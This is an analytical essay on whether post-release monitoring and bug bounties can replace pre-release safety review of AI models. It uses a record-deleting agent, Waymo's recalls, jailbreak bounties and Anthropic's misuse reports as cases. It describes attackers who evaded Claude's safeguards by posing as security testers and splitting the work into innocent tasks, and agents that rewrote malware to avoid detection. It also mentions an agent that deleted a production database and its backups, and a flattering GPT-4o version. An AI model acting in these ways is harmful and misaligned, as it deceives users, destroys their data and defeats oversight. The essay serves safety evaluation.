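METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, with about fifteen interviews. That is a serious investigation by current standards, but small for a company whose research is moving this quickly. If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast as before, they changed as much during those 11 weeks as they once did in 22. METR published its judgement on the July models in November, about 16 weeks after the date it was assessing.

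OpenAI will probably release several models during Apollo's four-month assessment. It planned one Astra model for October, cancelled it and released the next in November. Apollo can still find out whether OpenAI's tests and monitors work, which is useful for every later model, but it can't check each one before release unless OpenAI agrees to wait.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit as soon as they read about it. But if a model already in use sometimes deletes data by accident, customers who haven't been told may lose data they could have backed up. The waiting period should depend on whether publication would help attackers more than users.

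Few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the equipment and expertise to repeat OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review them instead. Good reviewers can also be wrong in their overall judgement. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it looked at Anthropic's data, and that its members did not all agree afterwards.

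Some oversights can be found without rare expertise. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its *classifiers*, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. The discovery led the company to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer could have read an excellent argument that those classifiers made a model safe and approved the release without asking anyone to check that they covered everything they were supposed to.

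## When can monitoring after release replace review before it?

*Monitoring* means watching a system in real use to detect failures and stop them. It provides evidence that review before release can't. The tasks come from real customers, so testers don't have to guess what customers will ask for, and there is no test for the model to recognise. Monitoring also takes little effort to start and doesn't delay the release. But by the time a developer learns of a failure, it has usually affected somebody.

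Monitoring can replace a review if four conditions hold:

- Somebody, or some program, will notice the failure when it happens.
- The operator can detect the failure and shut the system down before the harm spreads far.
- People can tolerate or repair each failure that happens before the shutdown.
- The operator still controls every copy of the system.

A chatbot that sometimes recommends restaurants that have closed meets all four conditions. Users complain, a wasted trip is a small loss, and the company can correct its only copy of the model the same day. A model with published weights that explains how to make a nerve agent meets none of them. The person who gets the recipe won't report it, and nobody can take back the recipe or the model. The record-deleting agent falls in between, and much depends on how good its customers' backups are.

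### What a slow response costs

On average, the harm that a faulty system does before its operator stops it is:

expected harm before shutdown = uses per day × failure rate × harm per failure × days to detect and stop

Suppose the record-deleting agent wrongly deletes one record in every 10,000 tasks, and each lost record costs a customer $2,000. At a million tasks a day, the agent wrongly deletes 100 records daily, which costs customers $200,000. The total loss is $600,000 if the developer withdraws the agent after three days, and $73 million if nobody notices for a year.

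Whether the $20 million review described earlier is worth holding can therefore depend on the speed of the response. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of having this defect, and the review would catch it 60% of the time. If the defect would otherwise go unnoticed for a year, the review saves about $22 million on average, slightly more than it costs. If the developer would catch it in three days anyway, the average saving is only $180,000.

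The time needed to stop a system includes the time people take to decide, which can be hours, as in OpenAI's isolation failure of September 2026.

The formula works best when failures occur at a steady rate and do their harm immediately. An agent that misreads 29 February might make a whole year's mistakes in one day, before a three-day response could help. Some harm continues after the shutdown, as when people pass on a leaked method. The "harm per failure" then has to include this later harm, which switching the system off does not reduce.

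### Three failures to be sure of seeing one

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3 ÷ *p* uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure that occurs at rate *p*. The number of failures to expect in that many uses is:

*p* × (3 ÷ *p*) = 3

The loss is about the same however rare the failure is, but a rarer failure takes longer to cause it. If the agent wrongly deletes a record once in a million tasks, customers lose about three records in the three days it takes to perform three million tasks. If it does so once in ten million, they lose about three in a month.

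A developer who stops the agent at the first deletion does better, because only one customer loses a record. But that requires detecting every deletion and stopping the agent immediately. With a less than perfect monitor, the average is roughly:

failures before shutdown ≈ (1 ÷ share of failures detected) + (failures per day × days to respond)

The first part counts the failures up to and including the first one the developer detects. The second counts the failures that happen while the developer responds. Suppose the developer detects half of all wrongful deletions and takes half a day to respond. Customers then lose 2 + 50 = 52 records at a failure rate of one in 10,000, and about two at a rate of one in ten million.

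A quick response thus greatly reduces the harm from common failures but does almost nothing for rare ones. To limit the harm from rare failures, the developer has to detect a larger share of them. If it detects only one deletion in five, customers lose five records on average before it learns of the problem, and about one time in twenty they lose 14 or more.

Measuring the rate of a failure mode takes far more failures than discovering it does. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, which explains RAND's figure of 8.8 billion miles for self-driving cars.

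Developers who rely on monitoring learn the failure rate from failures their customers suffer. That may be acceptable when a failure means a lost customer record, but not when a single failure could kill thousands of people, however quickly the developers respond.

The best objection to this argument is that a monitor can act before the harm happens. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring that detects worrying behaviour and triggers automatic safeguards or human review. Suppose a monitor checks each deletion the agent proposes, and blocks and records 90% of the wrongful ones. The developer can then expect to see about ten attempts for every record that customers lose, and can learn about the problem mostly from blocked attempts.

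This is an improvement, and for many agents it may be enough. But the 90% is a claim about the monitor that somebody has to establish before customers depend on it. If the monitor doesn't recognise a kind of deletion, the deletion will go through and the log will show no attempt. The primer acknowledges that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. When a single failure would be intolerable, the monitor is one of the things reviewers most need to examine before release.

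### A staged rollout of the record-deleting agent

In a *staged rollout*, the developer first releases a system to a small share of users or tasks, then widens the release as evidence comes in. Suppose the agent gets 1% of customers' tasks for 30 days and performs 300,000 tasks. The developer compares the database before and after each task and finds no wrongful deletions. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. After full release, at a million tasks a day, that bound still allows up to ten wrongful deletions a day.

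The developer can continue in larger stages:

| Share of tasks, for 30 days | Tasks | Upper bound if no failures occur | Deletions this allows at full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
| 10% | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 a day |
| 100% | 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 every ten days |

A staged rollout can't certify a very low failure rate before full release, because full release produces almost all the evidence. Only the last stage provides enough evidence for the one-in-ten-million limit in the certificate imagined at the start, and by then every customer has been using the agent for a month. Reaching the same bound at 1% of traffic would take more than eight years.

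A staged release works well for limiting the damage from common failures. If the agent really fails once in 10,000 tasks, customers in the first stage lose about one record a day. The developer will probably learn of the problem within a day or two, and if it takes another day to respond, customers lose about one more record. After a full launch, they would lose a hundred records during that extra day.

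A staged release protects much less against rare failures. If the agent fails once in a million tasks, the first stage has a 74% chance of passing without a deletion. Having seen no failure, the developer would then widen the release, and at full scale customers would lose a record every day.

A developer could run 300,000 tasks on a copy of a database before release, possibly for less than the pilot would cost. The pilot's advantage is that its tasks are real, but how much this helps depends on who takes part. Customers who volunteer may have tidier databases than the rest, so choosing participants at random gives better evidence. A 30-day pilot also includes one month-end but probably no year-end, when companies may close thousands of old accounts at once. If the developer changes the model or its permissions partway through, tasks done by the old version no longer count towards the bound.

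The customers in the first stage also bear a risk for everyone else's benefit. They should know they are in a trial so they can keep extra backups or decline to take part.

### When deleted records can come back

Mistaken deletions cost less if the records can be restored. Suppose the database hides a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it, and a customer who spots the mistake in that time can restore the record for $50 of staff time. The three failures a developer should expect while looking for one then cost about $150. Ten deletions a day, the most a clean first stage allows, would cost $500 instead of $20,000.

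With these figures, monitoring can reasonably replace most of a review. Delaying the agent for months to prevent failures that cost $50 each would be hard to justify, particularly if the delay cost millions.

However, customers can still lose records permanently, now on the thirtieth day instead of the first. If the agent wrongly deletes ten records a day and customers notice 95% of these deletions in time, they still lose about 180 records a year. The developer can reduce this loss fairly cheaply by keeping deleted records for longer, or by sending each customer a weekly list of what the agent deleted.

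The recovery system needs its own test before release. Testers should delete a few thousand records and restore them, then check that the agent has no permission to empty the store of hidden records. The permission check matters because the agent that deleted PocketOS's production database also deleted its backups. This test is much smaller than a full review of the agent's behaviour, and it is probably more useful for this failure.

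In light of Vassilev's theorem, NIST similarly advises operators of AI systems to plan for recovery "when, not if" an attack succeeds, in addition to constant red-teaming.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Driverless taxis are the best example of evidence gained through use. Waymo, which runs the largest such service, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

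No test track could have produced this evidence. The published rates imply that, while it was being collected, Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured somebody, though the cars were not necessarily at fault, and that human drivers would have been in about 1,020. Because driving was already dangerous, people could learn about Waymo's cars while suffering less harm than they would have otherwise. That makes monitoring much easier to defend here than for a system that introduces a new danger.

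The comparison seems sound, although it depends on some adjustments. About 32% of injury crashes aren't reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human crash rate. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be roughly 74%. But Waymo also found 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, without making this adjustment. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles, according to the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

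The figures have gaps that matter for certification. They combine every version of Waymo's software, so a recent version could be worse than the average. Waymo also hasn't driven enough to make a separate claim about deaths, even though its total is close to the 275 million death-free miles in RAND's calculation. The comparison covers only ordinary streets because the cars had driven too few miles on freeways.

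In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*; TechSpot, *Waymo recalls 3,871 Robotaxis after cars drove into active construction zones*).

The failure recurred within months, and on 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Three cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass a police car holding back traffic. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the DMV acted because cars kept entering work zones despite an earlier restriction and the repairs Waymo had made after similar incidents on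 18 May.

The order applied only to California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in the state for the second time in 2026. Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. They covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* adds that the company knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still working on a repair.

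In several ways this is monitoring at its best. A taxi in a construction zone is easy to see, the company could take every car off the freeways, and the problem was found before it had hurt anyone. But the May incidents didn't lead to a lasting fix, so road workers faced the same danger again in the autumn. It was probably partly luck that no one was hurt.

The problem would not have shown up in the crash statistics. A car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds miles but no crashes to Waymo's record, which makes the record look slightly better. Operators have to decide in advance which near misses to count. They also need someone with the power to stop the system, which in California was a regulator.

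Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, then uses road data to check whether that process is working, so its monitoring doesn't replace review. The company also cites RAND modelling, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That finding supports releasing a car without waiting for it to become much safer, but only after the developer has good evidence that it is already safer than human drivers.

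### Attacks that finish before anyone notices

Monitoring worked less well against people who were trying to avoid it. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. It believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and a handful of successful intrusions.

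The intrusions had begun by the time Anthropic detected the campaign. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. They also divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. The attack eventually lasted long enough to trigger detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the full extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations.

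Attackers needed much less time than that. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to log in to a database with stolen credentials, copy its contents and sort them by value to the attackers. A human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes checking the results. Banning an account afterwards stops the next theft but doesn't recover the data.

Later cases followed a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence-gathering, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it.

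Criminals were just as quick. In one breach of a software company, they went from first access to bulk theft in hours. In another, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One attacker also stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Activity under a stolen key appears to come from a legitimate customer, which may be why the misuse lasted so long.

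These are the most notable cases that Anthropic found, so they aren't a fair sample of misuse and can't show what share of attacks the company detects. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the number it missed is unknown. If it misses most such accounts, the harm is much greater than the published cases suggest.

A review before release might not have prevented the attacks. Defenders need the same skills the attackers used, which is Anthropic's stated reason for continuing to release such models. Monitoring also ended campaigns that would otherwise have continued. But before release, reviewers could have hired people to attempt an attack in small, innocent-looking pieces and measured how long the company took to detect it. If detection took ten days and a theft takes six hours, the company would know that monitoring alone wasn't enough.

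### Failures that operators never see

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor the downloaded copies or switch them off, so the number of days before shutdown in the formula has no limit. Anthropic's reports cover only Claude use on systems Anthropic can see, so an attacker running an open model on a private computer would not appear in them.

A developer can still find and fix many ordinary failures by offering the model as a service for a few months before publishing the weights. This trial would reveal much less about what people do after retraining the model to remove its safeguards, because nobody in the trial can do that, so that risk needs a review before publication.

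Many failures go unreported even when the operator controls every copy. If people fail to report a third of injury crashes, they are unlikely to report most missing records, many of which belong to accounts that nobody has opened for years. Some failures please the people they affect. In OpenAI's trial, for example, users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o. A developer that waits for complaints may detect only one wrongful deletion in 20, which by the earlier formula means an average of 20 lost records before the first complaint.

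Checking a random sample of tasks helps because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a failure, but it is slow to find rare ones. If the developer thoroughly checks 1% of the agent's tasks and nobody complains, about a hundred wrongful deletions will occur before the developer finds one. Automatically comparing the database before and after every task would be much better, if the program can tell which deletions the customer wanted.

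Either method may require the developer to look at customers' records. A hospital or a law firm may refuse, sometimes because the law requires it to, and such customers often have the most to lose. The monitoring program could run on the customer's own computers and send the developer only a count of suspected failures. That would protect the records, but it would make failures harder to investigate, and the developer would have to trust customers to leave the program on. If a customer won't allow any monitoring, there is a stronger case for reviewing the system before that customer uses it.

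Monitoring may also become less reliable as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee frontier models are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute had expected. A detection rate that a developer measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's. The developer can measure it again by planting known failures among real tasks, using dummy records instead of customers' records, and counting how many the monitor catches.

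## When can a bug bounty replace review before release?

Monitoring detects failures that customers run into. A *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay outsiders who report a failure within a stated scope, gives them a reason to look for failures. If the developer opens the bounty before release, outsiders may find a failure before any customer does.

### How a bounty works

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) is a typical example. Its scope was a universal jailbreak, meaning one prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten biology and chemistry safety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first such prompt, $10,000 to the first team that got all ten questions answered using several prompts, and possibly smaller sums for partial successes. Only applicants OpenAI accepted could take part.

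When reports arrive, staff have to *triage* them, which means working out whether each one is genuine, new and in scope, and how urgent it is. The developer then fixes the flaw and agrees with the finder on whether and when to publish it.

Jailbreaks are hard to triage because AI companies have no agreed measure of how serious one is. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily an attacker could obtain it. In one hypothetical example, a jailbreak makes a model find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would be at the lowest level today because every scanner detects it.

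### What outsiders add

A bounty can bring in hundreds of people with different habits and training. When Anthropic ran one with the bounty company HackerOne, the participants included professors, experienced contractors and newcomers. They tried role-play, ciphers, text inside images and slow escalation over many messages, and some used other language models to help write their attacks.

Bounty hunters choose where to look, and they will look where they expect to be paid. A developer can tell a hired team to check every route by which an agent might delete a record, including the tedious ones. In *Bug Bounties Are Not Security*, Schneier calls bounties a reasonable addition to a security programme but no substitute for hired testers.

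Lemos (2015) reports, in *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say*, that an analysis of the market for software flaws suggested that paying for private reports works best for exhausting the supply of easy-to-find flaws. This is useful, but it leaves the harder-to-find flaws for more patient attackers.

### What an unclaimed reward proves

A bounty can also help estimate how much it costs to find a flaw. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) proposed measuring a system's security by its *cost to break*, the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. The developer offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another flaw for less than the reward would profit from reporting it, so when the reports stop, the cost to break is probably at least as high as the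 reward.

A claimed reward puts an upper limit on what an attacker would have to pay for a flaw. If someone sells the developer a flaw for $20,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price. To avoid overpaying, the developer can start with a low reward and raise it over time. The person who can find the flaw most cheaply can't wait too long for a higher reward, because a rival may report it first. Ozment, in *Bug Auctions*, treats this as an auction and uses auction theory to improve it.

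Suppose the developer of the record-deleting agent offers $20,000 for a hidden instruction that makes the agent delete records without the customer's confirmation. A specialist who values her time at $100 an hour thinks 40 hours of work would give her a 10% chance of finding one:

expected cost of finding the flaw = (40 × $100) ÷ 10% = $40,000

Suppose a researcher would have to do $4,000 of work for a 10% chance at a $20,000 bounty. Her expected prize is $2,000, so she doesn't try. She would try for a $50,000 bounty, because her expected prize would be $5,000. The unclaimed $20,000 bounty shows that the flaw costs more than $20,000 to find, not that the flaw is absent.

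Even that modest conclusion holds only if enough skilled people know about the offer and judge their chances well. Suppose only amateurs have heard of it, and each would have a 1% chance after the same 40 hours. The flaw would cost an amateur $400,000 to find, so a $300,000 reward could go unclaimed even though a specialist could find the flaw for $40,000.

The inference also fails if attackers will pay more than the developer. If the reward is $60,000 and a criminal gang offers $200,000, a dishonest specialist who finds the flaw could sell it to the gang, and the developer would take the unclaimed reward as evidence of safety. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* acknowledges that buyers who want flaws for attacks can outspend those who want them for defence. A high cost to break also protects much less when an attacker can reuse a single jailbreak against thousands of customers.

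### Anthropic's two trials

In 2025 Anthropic published results from two large trials of its *Constitutional Classifiers*, programs that screen what users send to a model and what the model writes back. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The output classifier can stop a reply partway through.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the bounty with HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, of whom an estimated 183 were active. Participants had two months to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak that worked on all ten would earn up to $15,000. To count, an answer needed at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

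None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but when the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, none contained more than five. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants had spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 an hour, so many participants were probably working partly for interest or reputation. The hours are therefore better evidence of effort than the size of the reward is.

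One report at first seemed completely successful. Because of a programming error, users could see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues attributed the result to the surrounding software and didn't count the report as a universal jailbreak. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but a certificate for the whole product would have to count it, because a weapon-maker would have got the answers whichever component failed. The error also served as an accidental positive control, since it was a real flaw and a participant found it.

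The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not sensibly sell it. The company then trained improved classifiers on many more examples of harmless content. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the new classifiers blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement, doesn't state which classifiers were used, but they were probably the improved ones, because all eight questions were about chemical weapons.

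Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total. One winner, a two-person team, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline case, which involved feeding the model parts of an answer and changing the prompt considerably for some questions. Anthropic judged that the other two had not used universal jailbreaks.

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is only 0.6%. But all four winners of the public challenge got detailed answers to every question. Eight answers are just as useful to an attacker who needs them if they came from several prompts instead of one. For judging the danger, the number of winners therefore seems more relevant than the number who used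 a universal jailbreak, which was one.

The public challenge doesn't show that the earlier result was wrong, because its participants faced different questions and probably a much less restrictive system. They could also see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, but in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses.

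The two results would have been compatible even if the systems had been equally hard to break. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If each hour were an independent attempt with that success rate, 4,720 hours would still produce none 28% of the time. By the rule of three, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak ruled out only rates above about one per 1,600 hours. The real evidence was weaker still, because a person's second hour of work depends heavily on the first. Anthropic's announcement on 3 February was therefore not a certificate that nobody could break such a system, and one was broken within a week.

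### The bounties of 2026

Anthropic now runs a continuing bounty for universal jailbreaks. According to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company also uses the bounty to test whether its monitoring can detect vulnerabilities.

SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty on Claude Fable 5 ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak. By the same calculation as before, this rules out only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to it after learning that Amazon researchers had got around its safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

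The researchers had made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was a minor jailbreak, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same code. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on the model on its first day, down from 91 for Claude Opus 4.8. Hall was writing for 0DIN, a company with an interest in finding jailbreaks, so the count deserves some caution.

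None of this contradicts the bounty result, which concerned only universal jailbreaks. But the government acted on a narrow jailbreak. A developer that might have to withdraw a model over narrow jailbreaks should also pay people to find them. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for reports of any potential jailbreak of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

OpenAI has run a series of biology bounties, usually with a top reward of $25,000. It announced the first two, for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 that September, after deploying the models, according to its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions from ten to five and covered the model only in the Codex desktop application. A failure in another product, with different safeguards, would have been outside its scope.

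In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement doesn't mention whether anyone had claimed the earlier rewards or how many hours people had spent trying. The company may have raised the reward because nobody found a jailbreak, because someone did, or to attract better applicants. Without that information, outsiders can't use the reward as evidence of safety.

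OpenAI pays considerably more for some conventional security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the top payout is for exceptional critical findings. The difference may reflect what such flaws sell for elsewhere rather than how much harm OpenAI expects from each.

### Why researchers may not report what they find

Searching for failures can break a company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal, and that some researchers feared lawsuits. The paper warns that such fears can push researchers towards milder problems and leave the most serious failures least explored.

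It proposes two protections. Under a *legal safe harbour*, companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who work in good faith and follow the rules on disclosure. Under a *technical safe harbour*, companies also promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts qualify, or they could review suspensions through an open appeals process.

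Legal risk also makes finding a flaw more expensive for legitimate testers than for criminals. Suppose the specialist in the earlier example sees a 1% chance that 40 hours of testing will lead to a lawsuit costing her $100,000. That adds $1,000 to the $4,000 cost of her time and raises the expected cost of finding the flaw from $40,000 to $50,000. A $45,000 reward would no longer attract her, but a criminal who ignores the law could still find the flaw at an expected cost of $40,000.

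HackerOne introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue over authorised research and to support researchers if someone else sues them, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. The US Justice Department has had a policy against prosecuting good-faith security research since 2022, but HackerOne's chief legal officer says it doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne's framework is voluntary, so it protects researchers only from the companies that adopt it.

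It is harder to decide how much secrecy a bounty should require. Publishing a working biology jailbreak could help someone build a weapon, so OpenAI has good reason to require confidentiality. But the same jailbreak may work on other companies' models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that organisations don't share reports by default, so the finder has to contact each affected company. Their system lets a researcher send one report to several organisations. A confidentiality agreement could allow this private sharing and still forbid publication.

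### When reports arrive faster than repairs

AI has made bug reports much easier to write. In July 2026 GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bug bounty into public and private programmes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

Suppose a company's staff can check 100 reports a week but 400 arrive. After ten weeks, 3,000 reports are waiting. If staff take them in order, a genuine warning that arrives then will wait 30 weeks, and customers will remain exposed to the flaw in the meantime. Admitting only selected participants shortens the queue but gives up some of the variety that makes a bounty worth having.

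After staff confirm that a report is genuine, engineers still have to repair the flaw. If staff check 100 reports a week and five are genuine, but engineers can repair only three flaws a week, the number of known but unrepaired flaws grows by about a hundred a year.

Fixing a jailbreak can also make the product worse. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A developer that responded to every report this way could end up with a system like the 2025 prototype, which was hard to break but refused nearly half of its users' requests.

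### When a bounty is enough

A bounty can replace much of a review when people can demonstrate the failure safely and the developer can verify their reports and repair the flaw before anyone suffers a permanent loss. The record-deleting agent could meet these conditions if the database keeps deleted records for 30 days. Hunters could work on test accounts with invented customers, and the logs would show whether a trick had worked. The developer would also need enough staff to confirm and repair a flaw well within the 30 days.

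Even then, the bounty would mainly find ways to trick the agent. Few people would run a million ordinary tasks hoping that one goes wrong by accident, so the developer would still have to compare the database before and after customers' tasks.

A model that might help someone make a biological weapon fails the last condition. Once the model is public, the first person to find a jailbreak may use it instead of reporting it, and fixing the jailbreak later won't undo what that person learned. This risk remains even if the developer lets participants demonstrate jailbreaks safely by choosing test questions whose answers aren't dangerous in themselves, as Anthropic did in its HackerOne trial.

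For such a model, the bounty has to run before wide release. The developer should vet the participants, give them the model and safeguards it plans to release, and be ready to delay the release if they succeed. If they don't, reviewers still have to judge whether enough skilled people tried for long enough. The developer can help reviewers judge this by planting a known weakness in a separate copy of the system and offering the same reward for breaking it. If nobody finds that weakness, an unclaimed reward on the real system is poor evidence that it is safe.
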